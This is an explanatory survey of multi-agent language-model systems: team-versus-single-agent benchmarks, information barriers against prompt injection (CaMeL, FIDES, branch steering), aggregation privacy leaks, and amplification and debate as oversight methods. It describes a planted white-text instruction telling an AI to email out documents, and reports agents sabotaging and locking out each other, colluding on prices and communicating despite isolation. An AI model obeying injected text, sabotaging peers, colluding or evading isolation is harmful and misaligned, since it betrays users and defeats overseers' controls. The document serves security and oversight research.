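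Agents can gain information by pooling different evidence, but not by discussing a text they all share. In *PACE*'s hidden-profile experiment, however, agents that each held part of the evidence scored below random guessing after their debate.

### Anthropic's research system of 2025

The best-known figure in favor of teams is now out of date. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Research, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. This appears to be a relative improvement. For example, if the single agent scored 40 points, the team would score about 76.

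According to Anthropic, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

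Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." It didn't report results for a single agent with the same token budget, so its results don't show how much of the 90.2% gain came from the design and how much from the extra computation. A single agent of that time had a window of 200,000 tokens and might not have been able to use four times the tokens well, so separate contexts were a practical way to use them. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

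The reported gains are much smaller with newer models, at least on BrowseComp. In a table in R&D World (2026), compiled from Anthropic's documents, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0 alone and 93.3 with several agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3 and 88.5, relative gains of 6% and 5%. The improvement looks larger when measured by failure rate, since the team of Mythos 5 agents failed 44% less often than one agent. These figures come without token counts, so the extra computation could again explain the gains.

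### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two explanations. The latest version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

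- In an independent team, agents work alone and the software joins their outputs, without a vote or a check.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator delegates to the other agents over several rounds.
- In a decentralized team, all agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also some messages between the other agents.

All designs had the same tools and the same limit on total iterations, so a single agent could run more iterations than any one member of a team. This is fairer than most comparisons, but it doesn't equalize the tokens used or the money spent.

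The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change for three of the team designs.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
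| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams did about as well as decentralized ones on the finance and crafting tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, every team did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better than the single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse. Those two tests had only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences on them mean little.

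The traces show the reasons for the two extremes. To answer a question about a merger, a single agent searched for news, then for official filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. A centralized team could look into several areas at once. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team split this task among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because the lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, and the messages about them used up part of the budget.

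The study also contains a widely quotable number, 17.2, that is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is

A_task = E_team / E_single

where E is the share of tasks that a system fails. For centralized teams on the finance questions, this is 36.9% / 65.1%, or 0.57, which means that they failed little more than half as often as one agent. For independent teams on the crafting tasks it is 83.0% / 43.2%, or 1.92. The study's overall values are about 1.1 to 1.3.

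The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. This does not mean that independent teams got 17 times as many tasks wrong, which would be impossible on the crafting tasks because a single agent already failed 43.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before it combines the results. Independent teams in this study also had no vote, which would have been the least computationally demanding way to catch some mistakes.

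### A longer run, more attempts or a team

A single agent can use a bigger budget by working longer, or by starting over several times and keeping the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with teams of agents on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Agents worked on each task for up to 12 hours and could call a scorer that graded every attempt. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. The teams had no manager, and members shared their findings on a forum.

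On a task that required sorting the nodes of a network into classes, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, so the extra time barely helped. Two agents that worked together for 6 hours each, which is the same number of agent-hours, averaged 57.4. Running separate 6-hour agents and keeping the best result also beat running 12-hour agents for the same total agent-hours, but the teams of two did better than either.

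A team of ten agents averaged 79.0 on this task, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The team also did better on seven of the other 11 tasks.

This leaves the question of how to use 100 agents. If results follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent results is

μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is about 1.54 for 10 results and 2.51 for 100. On the network task, separate agents have a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten have a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The formula therefore predicts a lead of 13% for the teams, and the measured lead was 17%. A single team of 100 is only one attempt, so its expected score is just its mean. It has no second result to fall back on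 when it settles on a poor approach.

Across all 12 tasks, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than 100 separate agents, and they did better on 10 of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. On all four, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. The formula is rough because many of the scores don't follow a bell curve, but it correctly predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks.

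Teams with an orchestrator, one member that assigned the work, did worse than teams of equals. At the same price, teams of the small Qwen model beat five separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, on four of eight tasks. Sol's runs scored high but resembled each other, so repeating them added little.

All of this depends on the scorer. Without one, the buyer's lawyers could ask ten teams for the total the manufacturer might owe, get ten different figures, and have no way to tell which is best.

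Other recent work is more favorable to large teams. According to Understanding AI, scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley published a paper on September 17, 2026, in which teams of agents scored higher on some tests than single agents with plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team ever finished. If this holds more widely, teams can do things that a single agent can't do even with plenty of time, but so far the evidence is a few examples.

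*Agensh* (2026) held elapsed time equal and let cost vary. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce complex software, and the average share of tests that their programs passed over five tasks was:

| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% |
| 8 | 20.68% |
| 32 | 26.52% |
| 128 | 28.78% |

That is an improvement for a user who needs the best possible program by this evening. But the 128 agents had up to 768 agent-hours, while the single agent had six hours. By the rule in *PACE*, the result can't show that coordination did better than spending the same total hours on separate attempts or a longer run.

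### Teams that write programs

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a job extra spending helps most. It uses ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, agents get a program that they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. A lead agent divided the job among workers, each of which saw only its own subtask.

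When all the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. A team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent if the lead waited while its workers ran, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if the lead kept working. With minimal instructions, letting the lead keep working lowered scores by about six points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. This loss disappeared when the lead was told to collect every report first.

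Several agents working at once can take longer than one agent if they do more work. The teams made between 44 and 140 tool calls per task, while the single agent made about 20. In Anthropic's 2025 system, parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% compared with an earlier version that did the same kind of searching one step at a time.

To compare designs with different costs, Samway and colleagues calculate the points gained per added dollar:

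η = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single)

where R is the average score and C the total cost. When the lead delegated only the planning and wrote and tested the code itself, the team gained 3.8 points per $100. When it delegated planning, writing and testing, the team got about the same score at twice the total cost, and gained 1.4 points per $100. The planners spent their time running the mysterious program to find out what it does, which is easy to divide. Code from several writers has to fit together, and more than four of them brought no further improvement because the lead had more files to integrate. The same was true of testers, who added little new information about the program.

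Planning was also the only stage where cheap workers were worth using. A Sol lead with planners running Luna, the cheapest model in the family, got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the added cost. When Luna agents wrote the code, the team did worse than a single Sol agent and cost more. Cursor had better results with cheap workers. They wrote most of the code in its swarm, and the program eventually passed every test, but Cursor used other models and a more elaborate review system.

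The best stage to delegate depends on the task. On Commit0, where agents start with a skeleton of the program and so don't have to discover its structure, delegating the writing helped most. Samway and colleagues chose not to match budgets, so their results show how to spend money on a team once someone has decided to use one, but not that a team beats four separate attempts by a single agent at the same price.

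### From ten agents to ten thousand

Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks for the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents in groups, notes that the scores kept rising but with diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement was from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so going from 30 agents to 100 mostly made the work faster.

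Economists have a simple formula for this. If N people (or agents) work on a job, they finish it

N^λ

times as fast as one would. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how well the job can run in parallel. If λ = 1, ten agents are ten times as fast. If λ = 0, nine of them are useless. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because values below 1 mean that the workers get in each other's way. N agents each work for 1/N^λ of the original time, so the total amount of work is

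N × 1/N^λ = N^(1−λ)

times what a single agent would have needed.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is close to economists' estimates for people. At 0.6, a job that takes one agent 40 hours would look like this:

| Agents | Speed | Time | Total work | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 hours | 1 | 40 |
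| 10 | 4.0 times | 10 hours | 2.5 times | 100 |
| 100 | 16 times | 2.5 hours | 6.3 times | 252 |

The uncertainty in Ord's estimate matters more as the group grows. If λ is 0.5, a group of 100 agents finishes 10 times faster than a single agent but does 10 times the total work. If λ is 0.7, the group finishes 25 times faster and does 4 times the work.

The formula assumes that one agent would eventually finish the job and that λ stays the same at every group size. The second assumption probably fails for large groups, because the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 4,950 in a group of 100. When *Avalon-M1* fitted curves to its own groups of agents, code grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, growing a team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score, which the formula cannot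 produce with any positive λ.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Noam Brown of OpenAI said on a podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, and gave most of it to the strength of the unreleased model.

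Brown could be wrong about the 10%, because nobody has the comparison needed to check it. *Avalon-M1* describes what appears to be the same run and says that OpenAI never tried a single agent. People also helped organize the work by choosing which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems and passing insights between groups. So the run doesn't show what 10,000 agents can do without people directing them.

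### Tasks where a team is likely to help

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 260 combinations to find out which features of a task favor a team. It picked the best design for 87% of the combinations that they had held back for testing. It was much less good at predicting the actual scores, where it explained about 37% of the variance. Two patterns stood out besides the difference between parallel and sequential work:

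- Teams tended to lose when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.
- Teams did worse on tasks that required many tools, which Kim and colleagues explain by the smaller budget that each member has for learning to use them.

The 45% figure shouldn't be treated as a general rule. The study covers only six kinds of task, and the one with the big gains was both easy to divide and hard for a single agent, so it's hard to tell how much each factor contributed. The office tasks also don't fit the pattern, since decentralized teams still gained a little even though a single agent scored 62.9%.

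There is, however, a simple reason why discussion should help weak agents more than strong ones. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the agents start above

p\* = a / (a + b)

If each round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 20% of the right ones, the share of agents with the right answer approaches a limit of 60%. A group that starts at 50% will improve, but one that starts at 80% will get worse because discussion misleads more of its agents than it corrects. The limit depends on these two rates, so it differs from one task to another.

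Some tasks can hardly be divided. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), agents handled requests from customers of airlines, shops and phone companies, where each step depends on what the customer says or does next. Teams did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and business, and the average loss across all 13 was 30.5 percentage points. About three quarters of the loss came from runs classed as exhausted, which suggests that teams often used up their budget before solving the customer's problem. Anthropic warned in 2025 that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents or tasks where all agents need the same context.

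Being able to check progress also helps. According to Understanding AI, teams in the Microsoft and Berkeley paper had their largest advantage on long tasks that allow such checks. A check lets a team discard a bad idea before other members build on it. It also makes it possible to run several teams and keep the best result.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, says that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have more trouble when they run for a long time with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The teams of equals in the experiments by Wang and colleagues did well anyway, perhaps because they shared a goal and had a scorer to settle disagreements.

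In the contract review, the reading is easy to divide but the matching is hard to divide, and nobody can score the final total. But a lawyer can check any single claim that an amendment cancels a cap by opening two documents, so the lawyers could have one agent read everything in two separate runs and combine the two lists of amendments. They should try that on the planted amendments before they pay for 60 subagents, because if two runs catch nearly all the planted amendments, there is little left for a team to find.

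## Information barriers between instances

An information barrier is a deliberate limit on what an instance may read, receive or send. Designers use these barriers because an agent that has read all 60 folders could leak all 60, and one misleading document could affect everything the agent does afterwards.

One purpose of these barriers is privacy. If some folders contain employees' medical records, an instance that never receives those folders can't repeat what is in them, whatever anyone asks it. The barrier has to cover messages between agents as well as the final answer, because an orchestrator may leave a diagnosis out of its answer after passing it to several subagents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports that, in systems where a coordinator delegates to workers, the leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. An audit of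 final outputs alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

Information barriers can also protect an instance that can take actions against instructions hidden in the text it reads. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so someone who can edit a document may be able to give the model orders, which is called prompt injection. Suppose a supplier's letter in folder 27 includes an instruction, in white type, for any AI reader to email the whole collection to an outside address. An instance with an email tool might do it. Developers train models to ignore such lines and add filters to catch them, but neither method is guaranteed to work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got through one combination of these defenses every time.

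Barriers also help keep judgments independent, as when reviewers don't see the author's reasoning. They prevent one instance from copying another's mistake, but they can't make identical instances think differently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

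### Planning without reading

The best-known barrier against prompt injection separates the instance that acts from the instance that reads. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a fuller version. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the general pattern, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes what CaMeL adds. Suppose the lawyers ask for a table of the liability caps in all 60 folders and want it emailed to the buyer's finance director. The work would go like this:

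1. A privileged instance, which can use tools, reads the lawyers' request and none of the folders. It writes a short program that opens each folder, asks for the cap, saves the answer, and emails a table of the answers to the director's address.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. When it reaches folder 27, it gives the text, including the white line, to a quarantined instance, which has no tools.
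3. The quarantined instance returns an answer. The code stores it under a name such as CAP_27 and doesn't show it to the privileged instance.
4. The code labels the answer with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before it sends the email, the code checks the labels against a set of rules. If they allow the email, it fills in the stored answers and sends the table.

The white line may mislead the quarantined instance, but that instance can't send anything, and the program set the recipient before anyone opened the letter. If each folder gets its own quarantined instance, the letter also can't affect the answers for the other 59 folders.

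It can still affect its own answer. The quarantined instance might report €5 million instead of €2 million, or fill the cell with a paragraph of false claims. The code can reject anything that isn't a number, which would keep out the paragraph but not the false amount.

### How the labels work

Kolluri and colleagues describe two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. The other lists who may read the data. If z is calculated from x and y, only people who may read both may read z:

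readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the lawyers, the buyer and an insurer may read contract 12, and the lawyers, the buyer and a bank may read contract 41. A total that includes both contracts may then go only to the lawyers and the buyer.

The code applies two rules to these labels. The trusted action rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced it. The permitted flow rule allows data to go only to people on that data's list of readers. A tool that only sends data has to satisfy just one of the two rules. The table of caps contains untrusted answers, but it may go to the finance director because he is allowed to read all of them.

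Because an action has to satisfy only one rule, some mistakes get through. For example, if the privileged instance mistakenly emails the lawyers' own confidential memo to the bank, the code allows it because no untrusted text was involved. The rules protect against attackers, but not against a planner that misunderstands what the lawyers want.

The design works less well when the next step depends on what a document says. The reader of folder 41 finds a reference to an agreement of 3 March 2021, and somebody should now look for that agreement. In CaMeL the privileged instance never receives the reference, so its program must already include a step that compares the date in every amendment with the date of every contract. If the instance didn't plan for misfiled amendments, the program won't include that step.

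FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, lets the privileged instance read a stored answer. After that, the instance's context counts as untrusted, and it needs a person's approval for consequential actions. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can instead ask a person to vouch for the text before the agent reads it. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the person approves once instead of ten times.

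### What the protection costs

Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a collection of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. Reported results differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance there. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. *AgentSys* (2026) also found that no attack succeeded, but with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent, which completed 63.5%. On a different test, AgentDyn, *Environment Steering* (2026) puts CaMeL among the defenses with few successful attacks and few completed tasks. Both unfavorable papers present a rival defense. The choice of model probably matters too, because writing a complete program without seeing any data is hard for a small model like GPT-4o-mini.

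Planning without seeing what the agent will encounter is even harder when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged instance write a plan with a branch for every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system completed 57% of the tasks that the undefended agent could do if it had five attempts, and 28% on the first attempt. The higher figure assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked. The system used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used nearly 30 times as many because it consulted the planner again at every step.

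Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons leave out a benefit. Many companies already require a person to approve every consequential action, and labels show which approvals are unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask every time completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without needing any approvals. That share rose to 35.5% with labels, to 50.1% when untrusted text was hidden as in FIDES, and to 59.1% when the agent was told about the rules.

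In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 28 linked websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They labeled each element of a page and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates the output of any instance that has read untrusted text. None of the attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. A defense that only checks whether data moves from one website to another let through 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks.

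The zero result follows from the design, so it holds only if the labels are right. Each website's operator has to mark which parts of a page come from strangers, and the user has to keep a list of operators to trust. If an operator marks a customer's review as trusted, the agent can again follow instructions in the review. SPIDES also required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and the experiment assumed that the user always recognizes a dangerous request. Real users who see many requests may start approving them without reading, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

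### What gets past the barrier

These systems assume that the user's request and the tools are safe. They don't protect against an attacker who tampers with a tool's description, or a user who pastes a malicious paragraph into the request. They also don't correct a model's own errors, so a quarantined instance can misread a clause even without an attack.

False information can also change what the system does if the plan has branches. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their plans included a routine step for closing cookie banners, so they put a fake banner inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan exactly, clicked on the banner and went to the attacker's site. They added two kinds of check, but some versions of the attack got past both. They had left out the rules on data flow, which are hard to apply to a bare mouse click, so they tested the split without labels.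 In the contract review, a plan might skip any contract that has ended. A supplier could then remove its contract from the total by falsely writing in a letter that the contract ended last year.

It isn't obvious whether that counts as a security failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. By that standard, a letter that only misstates a contract doesn't cause a security failure, even though the buyer gets the wrong total, because the reference agent would accept the false statement too.

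Some designers accept a weaker barrier for more flexibility. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which acts. Its developers can trade security against usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. A short hint loses information, as every handoff does, but it also leaves an attacker less room. The design has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might fit into a hint.

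### Answers that are harmless one at a time

A barrier can also fail when every instance behind it keeps its own secrets. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, give an example with three agents, each of which holds a different table and answers questions truthfully:

| Agent | What its table holds | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Names of customers | Customer 123 is John |
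| Sales | Purchases by customer number | Customer 123 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test |
| Insurance | Medical claims | Customer 123 has no claim for a heart condition |

Each answer reveals little about John's health by itself, but someone who collects all three can infer that he is worried about his heart and has no diagnosed heart condition. This inference could be wrong, since John may have bought the monitor for his mother, but a wrong guess could hurt him as much as a right one.

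Answers can also identify somebody without giving a name. Suppose the manufacturer won't say which of its 60 suppliers is threatening to sue, but three agents each answer one question about that supplier. One says that the supplier is in Portugal, as 12 of the 60 are. Another says that it makes castings, as 15 do, and the third says that it renewed its contract in 2024, as 20 did. If these traits are spread evenly, the number of suppliers that fit all three is

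60 × 12/60 × 15/60 × 20/60 = 1

Picking out one supplier from 60 takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The three answers provide about 2.3, 2.0 and 1.6 bits, so each reveals less than half of the secret, but together they reveal all of it.

Patil and colleagues tested defenses in 119 scenarios. An attacking agent running Qwen3-32B questioned several defending agents in turn. In some cases the combined answers would reveal something private, and in others something harmless that the agents should have helped with. The table gives the share of private cases in which the attacker failed, followed by the share of harmless cases in which the questioner succeeded.

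| What the defending agents do | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about their own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also check a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also estimate what the questioner already knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Share their question histories, and refuse if any agent objects | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

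In the first row, Qwen and Gemini show no sign of distinguishing the two kinds of case. Qwen's agents revealed the private secret 69% of the time, and the harmless questions succeeded at the same rate. Estimating what the questioner knows blocked far more attacks but also blocked useful answers. Sharing histories gave Qwen and Gemini a better balance between blocking attacks and allowing useful answers, though GPT-5 did about as well without shared histories.

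The attacker received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the leak rates are close to an upper limit. The models are also a year or more old. The agents kept their tables separate but had to share their conversations. Sharing these histories can help because the insurance agent, like the reader of contract 41, can't judge its own answer without knowing what the others have said.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies the same problem in a chain of agents, where each output may be safe but several together reveal a sensitive trait. It measures how much the outputs reveal jointly and derives limits on the total risk. Such a limit must still allow useful combinations. The buyer wants the orchestrator to join the clause in folder 12 with the amendment in folder 41, which a rule against combining answers from different folders would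 also prevent.

### Untold and unable to know

An instance can also work out something that no other instance has told it, because a barrier controls what goes into its history but not what it concludes from that history. If the lawyers leave the purchase out of the briefs to keep it secret, a subagent that has to list liability caps and the clauses that apply if the manufacturer changes owner could still guess that somebody is planning a takeover, because it knows from its training when lawyers ask for such lists. A shared file of amendments would also show it that other agents are reading other folders.

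In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents discovered each other. Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they could all use. Each was told to use a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

The agents noticed that something was interfering with their work, presumably from changes on the shared machine. They correctly concluded that other agents were there, but every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the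 truces, the agents recognized that they simply had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to step in.

The missing information did harm here because the agents assumed a hostile explanation. One sentence in each brief about the other agents might have prevented much of that harm, but Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

In another experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. When they had a private channel, they soon agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. All of them had the same costs, so similar reasoning may explain part of the match, but each agent could also see the others' prices on the board and follow them.

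A barrier between agents may also fail in practice. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test communicated with one another despite a setup meant to isolate them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Isolation is therefore something to test, and the buyer's lawyers could do it in two ways. They could put a long random number in folder 41 and search every other instance's trace for it. No instance could guess the number, so finding it elsewhere would prove that something had crossed the barrier. But an agent could pass on the meaning of a document without the number. To catch that, the lawyers could prepare two versions of folder 41, one with the amendment and one without, and run the review many times with each. If the barrier around the reader of contract 12 works, the version makes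 no difference to how likely any given report is:

P(report on contract 12 | amendment) = P(report on contract 12 | no amendment)

If that reader outputs "€2 million" in 95 of 100 runs with one version and 60 of 100 with the other, information is leaking. Detecting a small leak would take many more runs.

Neither test would reveal that a subagent had guessed the takeover, since it would make the same guess with either version of the folder. To check for such guesses, the lawyers could ask isolated instances what they think the work is for and count how many guess correctly.

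## Checking a whole answer by checking its parts

With enough time, the buyer's lawyers could read all 1,100 pages and check the total themselves. They couldn't do this for the larger manufacturer's 10 million tokens. A person can also read every line of a proof in an unfamiliar field and still not know whether it is right. Factored cognition is a proposal for supervising AI systems in such cases. People judge many small pieces of the work behind an answer, each of which they can understand in a few minutes, rather than the answer as a whole.

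Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she can't learn a new area of physics. Now suppose she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and also has 15 minutes, but it runs so fast that she gets its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The assistants could have 100 assistants each, and so on:

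| Levels of assistants | People | Total thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 101 | 25 hours |
| 2 | 10,101 | about 2,500 hours |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 250,000 hours |

Three levels of assistants provide more than a century of full-time work, but nobody in the tree thinks for more than 15 minutes. If the person at the top uses all 100 of her assistants, she has nine seconds for each one, including the time to write the question. Which problems such a tree could solve is an open question.

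Ought cares about this because a model can learn to imitate small, explicit steps and a person can supervise them. Its tutorial contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. The lawyers can't supervise the contract review by its outcome because nobody has the correct total.

### Iterated amplification

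Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the thought experiment into a way of training a model. Call the human expert H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks a few subquestions, one after another. X answers each of them, and H uses the answers to write a final one. The software records every step.
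2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine answers as H does.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to produce those final answers directly, without asking subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can handle only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X learns next. As this repeats, H and X together remain slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps improving to match them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an added safety check, in which the human and the current model together inspect the model as its training target changes.

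Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks. In one, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and X has to say where an item ends up after many rounds. To find its position after 20 rounds, H asks where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Learning to split the questions took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

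However, a hand-written program took the place of H. The experiment therefore shows that the training loop can work when somebody already knows how to split the problem, but it did not test whether people can split real problems.

The tree is also gone after training, because X answers in one go and may use a completely different method from the one H demonstrated. Christiano and colleagues see this flexibility as important, because treating a problem as a whole is often much more efficient. But a supervisor could no longer inspect the steps behind X's answers. At best, she could have the team work through the same question and compare the results.

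### Recursive reward modeling and debate

Two other proposals from 2018 use a similar tree. In one, recursive reward modeling, an AI system does the whole job, and a person evaluates the result with help from other AI systems. People first train each of these helpers on a smaller evaluation task, perhaps with help from still simpler ones. For the contract total, one helper might check the arithmetic and another might look for amendments the readers missed. A lawyer would then evaluate the total.

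In debate, two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues think debate differs from amplification mainly in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers them, whereas in debate the answers come from one of the debaters, which has been trained to defend a particular answer to the main question.

Debate can save the judge a lot of work. If each question splits into 100 subquestions, there are a million questions after three splits, but a debate can follow a single branch and reach one of them in three choices. This only works if the debater who is right can steer the debate to the other's mistake.

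### Three premises

The case for supervising a system through the parts of its work needs three things to be true:

- **Splitting:** hard questions can be divided into questions that a person can answer.
- **Local judgment:** a person can judge each part correctly while seeing little else.
- **Recombination:** if all the parts are correct, the whole is correct.

The contract review seems to fail when the answers are combined. Sixty judges could each correctly approve the cap in one folder and the total could still be wrong, because adding up the caps assumes that no folder contains a document that changes another folder's cap, and nobody has checked that.

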